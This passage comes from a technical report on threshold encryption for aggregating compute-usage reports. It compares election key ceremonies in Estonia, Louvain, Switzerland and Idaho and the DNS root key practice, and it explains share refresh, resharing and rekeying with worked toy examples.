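A key holder that refuses to take part blocks the total just as one that has lost its share does, and outsiders can't tell the two apart. This hardly matters in an academic society, since few people would want to ruin a board election. But a government might well prefer that nobody learned its national compute total, especially if a treaty limited it.

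When every share is necessary, the last key holder to act can also learn the total before deciding whether to release it. Once the others have published their partial decryptions, it can compute its own in private and combine them all. It can then publish its partial decryption, or withhold it and falsely claim to have lost its share. In the toy example, the third holder would see 3 and 18, compute its own value of 4, and know that the total was 9 before anyone else did. With a 2-of-3 rule, the other two can decrypt the total without it.

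Key holders can also refuse together, for example if two of them are allied governments or answer to the same ministry. The 1% figure can't be used to estimate that risk, which depends on who the key holders are and what they want.

### Keeping the threshold and copying the shares

IACR could have kept its 3-of-3 rule and required backups. Suppose each key holder keeps two copies of its share in different places, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of loss. Each holder then has a 0.01% chance of losing both copies, and the chance of losing the total is 0.03%, about the same as under a 2-of-3 rule with one copy per holder.

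Each copy is another way for a share to leak. If each copy also has a 1% chance of leaking, a given share has a 1.99% chance of leaking. But an outsider needs all three shares, and the chance of all three leaking is only about 0.0008%, compared with 0.03% for 2-of-3. Benaloh and colleagues also argue, without giving numbers, that copying a share is less dangerous than copying a whole key, because a thief still needs all the other shares.

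So backups look like the better choice if the only danger is a misplaced file. They don't help if a key holder refuses to take part in decryption, and they help little if one dies without telling anyone the password. Two copies that one person made on the same afternoon are also not very independent.

Benaloh and colleagues also describe pairing the key holders. Six people form three pairs, and both members of a pair have the same share. The arithmetic is the same as for backups, but now one member of each pair can be ill, absent or uncooperative without blocking the total. Reading a ballot still takes three people, one from each pair. Compared with 3-of-5, pairing needs one more person and can fail after only two losses, if both are in the same pair, but it works with the simplest method of key generation.

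An institution could also split its share among its own staff. Suppose that a regulator has the share 3 from the ElGamal example, where exponents wrap around at 11. It picks the line f(x) = 3 + 2x and gives three officials the values 5, 7 and 9. Any two of them can act for the regulator:

1. The first two officials raise 12, the first number of the aggregate ciphertext, to the powers 5 and 7 modulo 23. They get 18 and 16.
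2. Their weights in Shamir's method are 2 and −1, so they square 18 and divide by 16.
3. The result is 3, the same partial decryption that the regulator would have published with its undivided share.

The regulator can safely act as the dealer here because it is entitled to know its own share. It should still delete the original share after splitting it, or the split won't protect the share. If three institutions in a 3-of-3 arrangement each split their share this way, the total would be lost about 0.09% of the time, again assuming a 1% loss rate per person.

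This protects against a careless or corrupt official, but not against the institution. A minister who can give orders to all three officials can still use or withhold the share. The three officials should therefore count as one party when calculating how many would have to collude.

### Who else has a copy

The most dangerous backups are those that the key holders don't know about. Benaloh and colleagues observe that when a volunteer loses a share, people are likely to blame the election's organizer and the technology supplier more than the volunteer. Both therefore have a strong incentive to alter key generation so that they secretly get a copy of every share. Even if they only wanted to avoid an embarrassing failure and had no interest in anyone's vote, one party would then hold the whole key.

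The publicity around IACR's lost share can only have strengthened that incentive. A regulator that commissions the software for a compute-reporting scheme would be in the same position, since it would have to explain a missing quarterly total to a minister. If there is no official way to recover from a loss, someone may well build an unofficial one, so operators should ask for a recovery plan that specifies who keeps which copies and where.

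### What a lost share would cost a compute scheme

A lost election result can only be replaced by holding the vote again, and some voters may not bother or may change their minds. Compute figures are easier to replace. Providers already log chip-hours for billing, so if the key became unusable, the key holders could generate a new one and the operators could encrypt the same figures again. The five-operator scheme would be delayed by perhaps a few weeks, and totals already decrypted would be unaffected.

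This works only if the operators have kept their figures. The rules should require them to keep the figures at least until the total has been decrypted, and should specify what happens to an operator's records if it goes bankrupt or sells its data centers before then.

Resubmission also gives an operator a chance to report a different figure. With exponential ElGamal, the operator can prove that both reports encrypt the same figure m without revealing it. The second number in the old report is g^m · h^r, and in the new one it is g^m · k^t, where k is the new public key and t is a new random number. Dividing the first by the second cancels g^m and leaves h^r / k^t. The operator then uses an extension of the Chaum–Pedersen method to prove that it knows an r and a t that produce both this quotient and the first numbers of the two reports, g^r and g^t.

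To do this, the operator must have kept both its figure and r, and kept r secret, because anyone with r can calculate the mask h^r and open the old report. The precaution is worthwhile because, if a key holder had privately worked out the first total, a changed figure would reveal as much as a late correction.

A simple test would catch many lost shares before they could prevent decryption. Shortly before each reporting deadline, every key holder could publish a fresh Schnorr proof that it still knows its share, computed on the device it will use for decryption. The proof reveals nothing about the share, and if a key holder can't produce one, the operators can wait for a new key before encrypting anything.

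Since a loss usually means only a delay, a compute scheme can use a higher threshold than an election. With the same 1% risks, a 4-of-5 arrangement would lose the key about 0.1% of the time, 100 times as often as 3-of-5, but the chance that someone could read individual reports would fall from 0.001% to 0.000005%. However, any two key holders could then block the total by refusing to take part, and a new key would not help if the same two held shares of it.

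## Election key ceremonies in Estonia, Louvain, Switzerland and Idaho

In an election, a key ceremony is a witnessed procedure in which the holders of a split key generate, check, back up or use their shares. Benaloh and colleagues describe four such ceremonies, and official documents from Switzerland and Idaho add detail about what happened in practice. The four differ in who supplied the hardware and software, who kept the shares afterwards, and what an outsider could check.

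### Estonia: one key that several officials unlock

Estonians have voted online since 2005. In the early system, a hardware security module generated a single key pair and kept the decryption key inside. After the vote, once a minimum number of election officials had inserted their hardware tokens, called "cryptosticks", the module decrypted the ballots.

This resembles threshold decryption, but the officials held no shares of the key. Their tokens only unlocked the device, so anyone who extracted the key from it could read every ballot without anyone else's help.

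The module also decrypted ballots one by one. Secrecy therefore depended on officials first separating the votes from the voters' names. A later version added a verifiable way of shuffling the votes. Neither method would protect compute reports, because a figure of 2.2 billion chip-hours identifies the largest operator even without a name.

Benaloh and colleagues don't know what evidence the module gave to outsiders, but they assume it could attest that the key had never left it and list everything it had decrypted. The election committee did publish videos of the preparations. *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System* (2014) describes footage of election workers downloading setup software over an unencrypted connection, which would have let an attacker on the network replace the software.

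Zhang, Li and Willemson (2021) date Estonia's current online voting system, IVXV, to 2018. ERR News' *Online voting* reports that anyone may observe the count, that officials explain each step in Estonian and English beforehand, and that a mathematical proof links the decrypted votes to the encrypted ones. Gafgaf (2023), an observer's blog, argues that attending the count doesn't allow real scrutiny, and reports that observers have sent five demands to a parliamentary committee. The University of Tartu puts online votes at 45.8% of the total in the 2025 local elections.

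### UCLouvain: laptops that could not store or send anything

UCLouvain, a Belgian university, used Helios to elect its president in 2009. It chose trustees from different groups of voters, and they met in person with outside experts to make the key:

1. The trustees received laptops without hard disks or network interfaces, so the machines could neither keep a key nor transmit it.
2. They started Linux from a CD and ran a very short Python program, which was simple enough for the experts to review during the meeting.
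3. They saved the public and secret keys on several USB sticks, including backups.
4. They switched off the laptops and destroyed the CDs.
5. Once the public keys were on the election server, each trustee compared the published key with their own copy.

The trustees kept their own shares throughout. The software apparently came from a single source, but it was so short that this mattered less than usual. A trustee who couldn't program still had to rely on the experts.

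A computer with no disk or network can still generate a guessable key if its random numbers are predictable. Whoever had tampered with the Linux CD could then calculate every secret key later without receiving any data from the room. A key holder can guard against this by rolling an ordinary die 100 times, which gives about 258 bits of randomness, and hashing the results together with the computer's own random number.

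### Switzerland: four servers and a canton

Swiss Post runs an internet voting system for several cantons. It operates four servers, called control components. Each holds part of the decryption key, shuffles the encrypted votes and partially decrypts them. An offline computer in the canton holds another part and completes the decryption, which requires every part of the key.

The four servers run Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu and Windows, so that a flaw in one operating system doesn't expose them all. Adamiste (2025) audited Swiss Post's side for the Federal Chancellery against 124 criteria in *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system*. Three of the four servers are the same model, and all four report to one central monitoring system, but a separate team is responsible for each server. Swiss Post publishes the source code and the hashes of the compiled programs. Independent experts check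 that the two match, and installers compare the hashes again before using the software. Swiss Post always wipes a control component and reinstalls everything offline rather than updating it.

The auditors relied mostly on documents and interviews. The one server room they visited, in September 2025, did not comply with the rules. All six members of the data-center team had physical access to all four control components, although Swiss regulations prohibit anyone with access to one from having access to another. The log of the latest physical interventions also contained only one name, although the rules require two people to be present. Swiss Post introduced supervised access in October, and by December it had put each server in its own rack, with a different lock and the keys in separate safes. The system has improved since an earlier audit for the Swiss federal government, which found 24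 failures to comply, but without the visit the auditors would probably have missed the problem with the racks.

Benaloh and colleagues could not say how the cantons manage their part. Staatskanzlei Basel-Stadt's *Hardware und Infrastruktur* (2025), published by one canton's chancellery, describes much of it. The canton's IT department buys the computers. An outside contractor builds a single system image, a ready-made installation of Windows and other programs, and distributes it to the cantons. Swiss Post supplies the voting software, and cantonal staff check its hashes against those from a witnessed compilation. The computers stay in the town hall, in a safe with an eight-digit code, and two groups of staff each know four of the digits.

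The canton therefore has custody of its own hardware but runs Swiss Post's software. A malicious change to that software could affect both sides if reviewers missed it. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Catalogue of measures by the Confederation and cantons* (2023) includes a plan to study control components from other manufacturers and possibly introduce them in 2028.

In March 2026, the canton of Basel-Stadt lost the ability to decrypt its votes. Its part of the key came from a password, which it stored on PIN-protected USB sticks held by different people. Three days before a national referendum, it told the Federal Chancellery that decryption might fail. According to Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), there were three sticks, and the canton ran out of ways to read them. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) reports that 2,048 votes went uncounted and that the public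 prosecutor opened an investigation into possible electoral fraud. In April, Reversemode was still discussing both a technical fault and sabotage as explanations.

The canton's rules call for a backup of the password, so the backup presumably failed too. The canton's hardware document names only one current model of encrypted stick. If all three sticks were that model, they could have shared a defect, but a shared handling mistake would have had the same effect. The four operating systems at Swiss Post did not help, because decryption required the canton.

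### Idaho: citizens' keys in the administrator's custody

In November 2022, voters in one district of Franklin County, Idaho, could use a ballot scanner that included ElectionGuard. ElectionGuard's *End-to-End Verifiability in Real-World Elections* (2023) reports 111 ballots, while Benaloh and colleagues find 113 in the election record.

The two guardians were a former county clerk and a former member of an election oversight committee, and the assistant county clerk acted as administrator. The guardians used dedicated devices with pre-installed software, connected to the administrator's device by a local network without internet access.

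After the key ceremony, the election administrator kept the guardians' devices in safes, each with a lock that opened with its guardian's fingerprint. In case a device failed, the organizers also copied each guardian's private key to a thumb drive and stored the drive in the same safe as the device. A fire could have destroyed a key along with its backup, and a burglar who opened both safes would have had everything needed to decrypt the ballots.

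The report says that no individual could decrypt, so Franklin County presumably required both guardians, and the thumb drives were its only protection against a lost share.

Outsiders could check the result unusually well. MITRE, a non-profit research organization, wrote a verification program independently of Microsoft. The scanner's count, the ElectionGuard tally and a hand count of the paper ballots all agreed. These checks could not detect whether anyone had copied the guardians' keys. The privacy risk was smaller than it would be for compute reports, because the county kept no link between paper ballots and voters, whereas each operator signs its report.

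The scanner's manufacturer, Hart InterCivic, concluded that the system needed more redundancy, better disaster recovery and more protection from human error. ElectionGuard's next election, in College Park in 2023, again relied on local volunteers. The Center for Civic Design (2024) reports that the city recruited them to create the key and run the tally.

### Key holders who follow instructions

In all four cases, the key holders relied on the authorities for experts, hardware and software. Benaloh and colleagues conclude that key holders rarely act independently. They know of no election in which well-trained representatives of the public brought their own devices and software, and they don't expect this to become common. If only experts are chosen, the public may distrust them as an elite group.

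The number of parties who would have to collude can be much smaller than the number of key holders. Franklin County had two guardians, but one supplier's software handled both keys and one office stored them. The Swiss system divides its key among four servers and a canton, but Swiss Post holds four of the five parts.

Dependence on the organizer also makes it easier for the organizer to keep secret copies of the shares, and the criminal investigation in Basel gives organizers more reason to do so. Franklin County kept backups but documented them openly.

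Compute reporting has an advantage here because a regulator, an auditing firm and a large cloud company all employ security staff and can buy their own computers, which volunteers in a small town can't reasonably do. But these organizations may still choose one supplier for convenience unless the rules forbid it.

### Better hardware or simpler software

Benaloh and colleagues' main proposal is to replace the human trustees with secure enclaves that log every decryption. Each enclave would hold only a share of the key, unlike Estonia's single module. Key holders would no longer need to understand the procedure, but everyone would have to trust the enclaves' manufacturers.

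A more modest option is the trusted platform module, a chip in most business PCs that can attest which software the computer is running. Benaloh and colleagues consider it a poor substitute for a trustee because it doesn't hide the data the computer is processing. It could still help in a ceremony, since each key holder could bring its own laptop and prove to the others that it had started the program they had all reviewed.

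The other option is to keep human key holders and make the software simple enough for them to check, as UCLouvain did. The one-round protocol needs so little code that each institution's staff could write their own version. Three key holders can turn it into a 2-of-3 arrangement by each copying their share to a neighbor.

Five key holders can set up a 3-of-5 arrangement in a similar way. They create ten small keys, one for each pair of holders, and give each key to the three holders outside that pair. Any three holders then have all ten keys between them, but any two lack the key for their own pair. Each holder creates two of the keys and ends up with six. Recipients can check their copy of a key by raising g to it and comparing the result with the key's published public half. The joint public key is the product of all ten public halves.

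Cryptographers call this replicated secret sharing. It avoids polynomials and Shamir's weights, but it suits only small groups, because a 5-of-9 arrangement would need 126 keys. Even if the code is short, the full protocol would still need a security review.

### Nine steps for a compute-reporting key

For a 3-of-5 arrangement with exponential ElGamal, the ceremony could run as follows. Filming should start before the first step.

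1. Agree on the parameters and the threshold. The key holders sign a document that specifies the threshold, the numbers p, q and g or an elliptic curve from a published standard, the largest permitted report, and the date on which the key expires. It should also say what happens if someone drops out halfway.

2. Authenticate the key holders to one another. Each brings a signing key and hands its public half to the others in person. Swiss Post and the cantons exchange certificates this way, on PIN-protected USB sticks, because their offline machines can't check whether an outside authority has revoked a certificate.

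3. Prepare separately sourced devices. Each holder buys its own computer and installs software that it has written, compiled itself or checked against a published hash. The holders should coordinate enough to avoid all buying the same model. Each adds its own dice rolls to the computer's randomness.

4. Run the distributed key generation, with the proofs of knowledge that prevent one holder from choosing the joint key. If a holder receives a share that fails its check, it challenges the sender. Under the rules in ElectionGuard's documentation, the sender must then reveal the shares it sent. If they are wrong, the others remove it and start again with a replacement.

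5. Compare transcript hashes. Each computer hashes everything public that it sent or received, and the holders read the results aloud. They should compare all 64 characters of a 256-bit hash. An attacker could match the first eight by trying about four billion altered transcripts, which is well within the reach of an ordinary computer.

6. Check that the published key is the one they generated. Each holder recalculates the joint public key from the transcript and compares it with the public log. The operators must also compare it with the key in their own encryption software, since a genuine key on the log is useless if the software encrypts under a different one.

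7. Decrypt a dummy total. Someone encrypts a few invented figures and publishes both the figures and the random numbers, so that anyone can reproduce the ciphertexts. All five holders publish partial decryptions of the sum. There are ten ways to choose three of the five, and every combination must give the right answer. This is safe because no real report exists yet under the new key.

8. Store the shares and the backups. Each holder takes its share to its own premises and keeps at least two copies on different kinds of media, in different buildings. It then repeats the dummy decryption from each stored copy before erasing the share from the computer it used in the ceremony. A copy that nobody has tried to read may turn out to be worthless, as Basel's sticks did.

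9. Complete the record. Witnesses from the operators sign a list of who was present, which devices they used and what went wrong. The organizers publish the film, the transcript and the software. The cameras should cover the whole room but never a screen or sheet of paper that shows a secret.

The film is useful even when nobody in the room notices a problem, as the Estonian download shows. But the Estonian observers' complaint would also apply here, because you can't tell much about what computers are doing by watching people type. The operators need the transcript in a form they can check with their own programs.

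These steps cannot prove that a key holder made no secret copy of its own share, but the ceremony can ensure that nobody else got one, which is enough as long as fewer than three holders are dishonest.

### Where Paillier makes the ceremony heavier

Authenticating the holders, comparing the published key and witnessing the event are the same for both schemes. The other steps take more work with Paillier, mainly because the holders must search for a suitable N together.

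| Step | Exponential ElGamal | Paillier |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Take p, q and g, or a curve, from a standard | Also choose the length of N, the range of the integer shares and the number of primality tests |
| Devices and software | Short program; several independent versions are realistic | Long program; a second independent version would be expensive |
| Key generation | A few exchanges, which USB sticks can carry | Many exchanges, so the computers need a network throughout |
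| Transcript | Tens of kilobytes | Far larger, with proofs and discarded candidates for N |
| Backup of one share | 64 characters | About 1,000 characters |

The need for a network rules out laptops like UCLouvain's. The holders could connect their computers to an isolated local network, as in Idaho, but a malicious machine would then have a direct connection to all the others. The holders would also have to review the software weeks before the meeting, because nobody could read that much code during it. There, they could only check the software's hash to confirm that it was the version they had reviewed.

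The dummy decryption is more important with Paillier, because an N with too many prime factors or a mistake in the shares of d would probably show up as a wrong total.

Paillier shares are also more awkward to back up than ElGamal shares. A 256-bit ElGamal share takes 64 hexadecimal characters, short enough to print on a card and type in by hand, so it could be restored even if every USB stick failed. At the key length that Friedman and colleagues measured for ten parties, a Paillier key holder would need a printed machine-readable code and a trusted scanner.

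## Replacing keys and key holders: the DNS root key and refreshed shares

A compute-reporting key might have to last for years, while officials change jobs, companies merge and devices fail. The signing key at the top of the Domain Name System (DNS) is a better precedent for such a key than election keys, most of which last only a few months. The DNS translates names such as example.org into network addresses. ICANN, the non-profit organization that coordinates it, has kept a signing key in use since 2010 and has replaced it twice.

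### Who can use the DNS root key

A forged DNS answer can send someone to an impostor's website, so ICANN and Verisign sign the root zone, the top level of DNS. ICANN uses its key signing key (KSK) to sign other keys, which Verisign uses to sign the root zone for three months at a time. Many resolvers, the computers that look up names, store the public half of the KSK and use it to check everything else.

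The signing takes place at key ceremonies, usually held four times a year. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), staff from ICANN and Verisign attend, along with external auditors, community representatives and occasional guests. IANA, the ICANN function that runs the ceremonies, publishes scripts, audit logs, photographs and outside audit certificates in *DNSSEC Information*.

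The KSK is stored in hardware security modules at two sites. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a module, and none of the seven may have ties to ICANN or Verisign. Each officer keeps the key to an on-site safe deposit box containing a smartcard. The PIN for every card is 11223344, so the protection comes entirely from the boxes and the people.

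As in the early Estonian system, these officers unlock a device and hold no shares of the key. The backups do use secret sharing: seven other outsiders hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five of them can restore that key. The encrypted backups stay in ICANN's safes, so the seven can't recover the KSK by themselves.

Each of these seven must prove once a year that they still have their share. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* also requires them to travel to a ceremony every five years to test or update their card. In a compute scheme, the Schnorr proofs before each reporting deadline would serve the same purpose without travel.

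Key holders leave fairly often. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists 14 replacements between May 2022 and November 2025 among 21 positions: seven officers at each of the two sites and seven holders of recovery shares. At that rate, a group of five would lose about one member a year. Institutions last longer than individual volunteers, but their employees who look after a share also change jobs.

A departing officer hands over a metal key at a final ceremony, and the smartcard never leaves the site. A share stored as a computer file is harder to take back, because the person leaving may still have a copy.

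### Two changes of the root key

ICANN planned the first replacement, or "rollover", for 11 October 2017 but postponed it two weeks beforehand. CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017), written by a Verisign engineer, attributes the delay to data from some resolvers that had recently begun to report which keys they trusted. Of these, 6% to 8% still trusted only the old key. After the change, they could not have looked up any name until somebody corrected their settings.

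The plan allowed for a delay, and there was no urgent security reason to change the key. ICANN investigated the reports and made the switch exactly a year late, on 11 October 2018. Two weeks later, ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) reported only a handful of affected resolvers, all of which had recovered as far as ICANN knew, and two internet providers with outages that might have been related. The ICANN community had agreed beforehand how much damage would justify going back to the old key. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reports that the problems were far below that level.

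The second replacement took longer to prepare. IANA generated a key in April 2023 but abandoned it because ICANN was moving to new hardware security modules and needed a new key for them. IANA generated that key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025, 21 months before its first use. By July 2026, more than 95% of reporting resolvers had adopted it, according to ICANN.

The new key has signed the root zone since the switch on 11 October 2026, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), from Japan's domain registry JPRS, reports ICANN's assessment that the change had gone to plan. ICANN had heard of some affected systems, however, and was still examining whether the change was the cause.

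The old key remains valid until 11 January 2027, when IANA plans to revoke it. IANA intends to remove it from the root zone on 22 March and to begin deleting it from the hardware on 29 April. Deleting the key before this one took two ceremonies in 2019, three months apart. IANA's policy forbids archiving the private half.

### What changes when the key decrypts

A retired signing key soon becomes harmless, because resolvers stop trusting it and reject any signatures a thief makes with it. A retired decryption key, however, can still decrypt every report that an operator encrypted under it. Taking the public log of reports offline would not help, since anyone could already have copied them.

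When the pandemic made travel difficult, IANA signed three quarters' worth of keys at a single ceremony in April 2020, and did so again in February 2021. A scheme for summing compute figures couldn't work ahead in this way, because key holders can't decrypt a total before the reports exist. It would need enough key holders to be available every quarter.

Distributing a new key, though, is much easier for a compute scheme than for ICANN. The scheme has to reach five operators, while ICANN has to reach resolvers all over the world, most of which it doesn't control. If even one operator encrypted under the old key, the masks would not cancel and the total would be unreadable. Each operator could therefore post a signed hash of the new public key before the deadline, much as the resolvers reported which keys they trusted. Each report should also include that hash in its signed contents.

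IANA now aims to change the KSK every three years and to publish each new key about two years before it is needed, so a replacement is ready in an emergency. A compute scheme could keep a spare key in the same way. The key holders would have to store the spare shares separately from the current ones, or one accident might destroy both.

### Refresh: new shares of the same key

Replacing the key is often unnecessary. If the danger is that a thief might collect shares one at a time, the key holders can change the shares and leave the key alone. Amir Herzberg, Stanisław Jarecki, Hugo Krawczyk and Moti Yung published the standard method, proactive secret sharing, in 1995. (Yung is the key holder who lost his share in the 2025 IACR election.)

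For example, take the decryption key 6 from the ElGamal example, with the public key 18 and exponents that wrap around at 11. In a 2-of-3 arrangement, the holders have points on the line 6 + 4x, so their shares are 10, 3 and 7. To refresh them, they add a line that passes through zero at x = 0, here 5x. The new line is 6 + 9x and the new shares are 4, 2 and 0. (A share of 0 is as good as any other.)

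Holders 1 and 2 have the weights 2 and −1 in Shamir's method. Their new shares, 4 and 2, give 2 · 4 − 2 = 6, the same key as before. A thief who has holder 1's old share, 10, and holder 2's new one gets 2 · 10 − 2 = 18, or 7 modulo 11, which is not the key. The thief learns nothing about the key from combining an old share with a new one.

No single holder should choose the 5x, because it would then know how to convert everyone's old share into the new one. In Chen and Lindell's version, every member of a quorum contributes part of it. For example, holder 1 might pick 2x and holder 2 might pick 3x, which add up to 5x.

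| | Old share | From holder 1 | From holder 2 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 15 = 4 |
| Holder 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 13 = 2 |
| Holder 3 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 22 = 0 |

Each contributor also publishes g raised to its coefficients, as in key generation. Holder 1 publishes 2⁰ = 1 and 2² = 4 modulo 23. Holder 3, which received 6 from holder 1, checks that 2⁶ and 1 · 4³ both equal 18 modulo 23. The other holders can tell from the published 1 that the line passes through zero. Without this check, holder 1 could shift the key and make every existing report unreadable.

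The operators don't have to do anything, because the public key is still 18.

The benefit of refreshing shares depends on how often the holders do it. Suppose that a thief has a 1% chance per year of copying each share, independently of the others, and that a 3-of-5 key lasts five years. The chance that the thief collects three shares that work together is about 0.11% with no refresh, 0.005% with a yearly refresh and 0.0003% with a quarterly one. Refreshing at these intervals does not protect against a thief who can break into three holders' offices in the same week.

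### Why the old shares have to go

These figures apply only if every holder erases its old share. If holders 1 and 2 both keep theirs, anyone who finds both old shares can recover the whole key by computing 2 · 10 − 3 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11.

Such a former quorum can read old reports. Operator A's report in the ElGamal example was (2, 3). Modulo 23, raising 2 to the old shares gives 2¹⁰ = 12 and 2³ = 8, so the mask is 12²/8 = 18. Dividing 3 by 18 gives 4, or 2², so A's figure is 2. The former quorum can also read every future report under the public key 18, however often the current holders refresh their shares.

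Erasing old shares too early is dangerous as well. The protocols by Chen and Lindell allow for a dishonest majority, so they can't guarantee that everyone finishes. Some honest holders may end up with new shares while others stop with only their old ones. In a 4-of-5 arrangement, if three holders switch and erase while two don't, neither group has enough shares and the key is lost. A 3-of-5 arrangement would survive any such split, because one group always has at least three. In either case, the holders should erase their old shares only after they have decrypted a dummy total with the new ones and signed a statement that it worked.

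The backups make this laborious, because five holders with two backup copies each have ten old copies to retrieve and destroy at every refresh, or 40 a year if they refresh quarterly. Deleting a file from a USB stick may leave the old data in a part of its memory that the computer can't access, so smashing the stick is more reliable. IANA scheduled the destruction of four retired hardware modules at its ceremonies in April and August 2026.

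Even then, a key holder can't prove that it has no other copy. Refreshing therefore protects against thieves much better than against key holders who intend to cheat.

### Resharing: new holders or a new threshold

When a key holder joins or leaves, the group can move the same key to the new membership. Chen and Lindell add a member by having a quorum compute the newcomer's share without anyone but the newcomer seeing it. Suppose that holders 1 and 2, with the new shares 4 and 2, want to give a share to a fourth holder:

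1. The weights for finding the value at x = 4, instead of at 0, are −2 and 3. Holder 1 computes −2 · 4 = 3 modulo 11, and holder 2 computes 3 · 2 = 6.
2. If holder 1 sent its 3 directly, the newcomer could divide it by −2 and learn holder 1's share. So each splits its number at random. Holder 1 splits 3 into 8 and 6, keeps the 8 and sends the 6 to holder 2. Holder 2 splits 6 into 10 and 7, keeps the 7 and sends the 10 to holder 1.
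3. Holder 1 sends the newcomer 8 + 10 = 7, and holder 2 sends 6 + 7 = 2.
4. The newcomer adds them to get 9, which is the value of 6 + 9x at x = 4.

The same steps can restore a lost share as long as a quorum of key holders still have theirs. They could not have restored the lost share in the IACR election, where the quorum was all three key holders.

To remove a member, the others refresh their shares and leave that member out. The threshold stays the same, so a 3-of-5 arrangement becomes 3-of-4, which can still decrypt after losing one more member but not two.

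Changing the threshold requires a more general method, which Yvo Desmedt and Sushil Jajodia described in 1997. Each member of an old quorum treats its share as a secret and uses a polynomial that fits the new threshold to deal pieces of it to the new group. Each new holder combines the pieces it receives into a new share, using the usual weights. Shoup's simple dealing scheme works for resharing as well as key generation.

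Resharing a key can't disable the old shares. If a regulator moves a key from 2-of-3 to 4-of-5 to reassure the operators, any two of the original three holders who kept their shares can still decrypt everything encrypted under that key. An operator that distrusted the old arrangement should insist on a new key.

### Rekeying: a new key for future reports

Rekeying creates a new key pair and retires the old one. It is the only one of the three operations that prevents a former quorum from decrypting future reports. It does not protect reports already on the log, which remain encrypted under the old key. If a quorum's shares may have leaked, the operators should assume that somebody has read all their earlier figures.

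With exponential ElGamal, the computation takes less than a second. The effort goes into precautions, such as confirming that everyone has the right public key. The holders can reuse the signing keys they exchanged in person at the first ceremony, so they may not need to meet again.

### Shares without a modulus

All of this is harder with Paillier because its shares are plain integers that can keep growing as the holders add random numbers to them, whereas an ElGamal share always stays below q.

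The earlier example split d = 456 into 101, 150 and 205. The holders could refresh these by adding 5,302, −8,911 and 3,609, which sum to zero. The new shares, 5,403, −8,761 and 3,814, still add up to 456, but they are longer, because the random numbers must come from a range far wider than d.

How fast the shares grow depends on the method. If the holders can safely draw their random numbers from the same range each time, 20 refreshes make a share at most 21 times as large, which adds a harmless four bits or so to a number several thousand bits long. Resharing adds more, because each holder has to hide its whole current share behind larger random numbers. With a typical safety margin of 128 bits, plus the factor of 5! = 120 that removes the fractions, each round adds at least 135 bits. After 20 rounds, a share that began at 4,295 bits, the length that Friedman and colleagues measured for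 ten parties, would have about 7,000. Decryption would take roughly 60% longer, since the time depends on the length of the exponent. That would be acceptable for a quarterly total, but the software would have to be designed to handle the longer shares.

Rekeying also takes far more work than under ElGamal, because a new key needs a new N, which the holders have to find by repeating the whole joint search.

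### One key per quarter

The key holders could also make a new key for every reporting period and destroy it as soon as they have decrypted the total. Benaloh and colleagues list key destruction among an election trustee's ordinary duties, and a compute scheme could treat each quarter like an election.

Replacing keys regularly limits what any one failure can expose. Suppose five operators each report quarterly for five years. A quorum that turns dishonest in the last quarter can read all 100 reports if one key was used throughout, but only five if the key changed every quarter. Once enough old shares are destroyed, neither a thief nor a court can recover the older figures. That matters if operators trust today's regulator but not its successors.

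The threshold determines how many holders must actually erase their shares. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, three must do so, because any three leftover shares are enough to decrypt. In a 5-of-5 arrangement, one honest holder is enough. Short-lived keys therefore make a high threshold more attractive. A lost share would delay only one quarter while the operators encrypted their figures again. If each holder has a 1% chance per year of losing its share, a 5-of-5 scheme has a 22% chance of at least one such delay in five years. A holder that refuses to cooperate remains a problem, since it could block quarter after quarter.

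Erasure does not stop a dishonest quorum from reading the reports before the key expires or from secretly keeping its shares. It also does not help if somebody breaks the encryption itself, because the ciphertexts stay on the log.

With ElGamal, generating a new key every quarter is practical. A 5-of-5 key can use the simple one-round protocol. For other thresholds, Chen and Lindell's building blocks take two rounds, and participants can connect at different times. The human effort would be comparable to that for the DNS root key, which has four ceremonies a year, though each crypto officer attends only one or two of them.

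Paillier suits this arrangement poorly because the holders would have to generate a new N every quarter. They could spare the time, but the software is complicated and could go wrong on each run. The holders could instead generate four keys in one yearly session and destroy one each quarter. A thief could then steal shares for future quarters too, but past reports would be as well protected as if the holders generated a new key each quarter.

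### Disputed figures after the key is gone

Suppose that two years later, electricity records suggest that operator A reported half the compute it used. A quorum of key holders could decrypt A's old report, perhaps under a court order, but only if the key still exists.

The report still binds the operator to its figure. A can reveal the figure and its random number r, and anyone can then encrypt the figure with r and compare the result with the log. In the ElGamal example, A's figure was 2 and r was 1, which gives (2, 3). If A now claimed to have reported 3, the second number would have to be 2³ · 18 = 6 modulo 23, but the log contains a 3. A can't choose a different r to make the claim fit, because the first number in the report fixes r. A Paillier ciphertext also has only one possible plaintext.

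The rules could require operators to keep each figure and its r for several years, and to open a report when a court or an agreed arbitrator demands it. An operator that refused, or said it had lost r, would face a penalty large enough to make honesty cheaper. The regulator would lose the power to see a figure without the operator's help. It could not check a suspicion without the operator knowing, and it might learn nothing from an operator that had gone bankrupt. It also could not later compute a subtotal that nobody had thought of at the time, which many operators would count as an advantage.

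A compromise is to keep the key for a fixed dispute period, perhaps one more quarter, and then destroy it. Similarly, under IANA's policy, a retired root key is kept for 30 days, and staff at each site destroy it at their next ceremony. For compute reports, though, each extra month gives someone more time to misuse the key. If operators keep their random numbers, immediate destruction looks better.

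### What should trigger each operation

| Event | Operation |
|---|---|
| A fixed date, for a key that lasts several years | Refresh, then erase the old shares and backups |
| A break-in or lost laptop that may have exposed fewer shares than a quorum | Refresh immediately |
| A lost share, while a quorum still has theirs | Restore the share, then refresh in case somebody finds the lost one |
| An employee with access to a share leaves | Refresh |
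| An institution joins, or leaves on good terms | Reshare |
| An institution leaves after a dispute, or two key holders merge | Rekey with a new set of holders |
| The operators want a higher threshold | Rekey |
| A quorum's shares may have leaked | Rekey, and tell the operators that their old reports may be exposed |
| Too few shares survive to decrypt | Rekey, and have the operators encrypt the unopened figures again |
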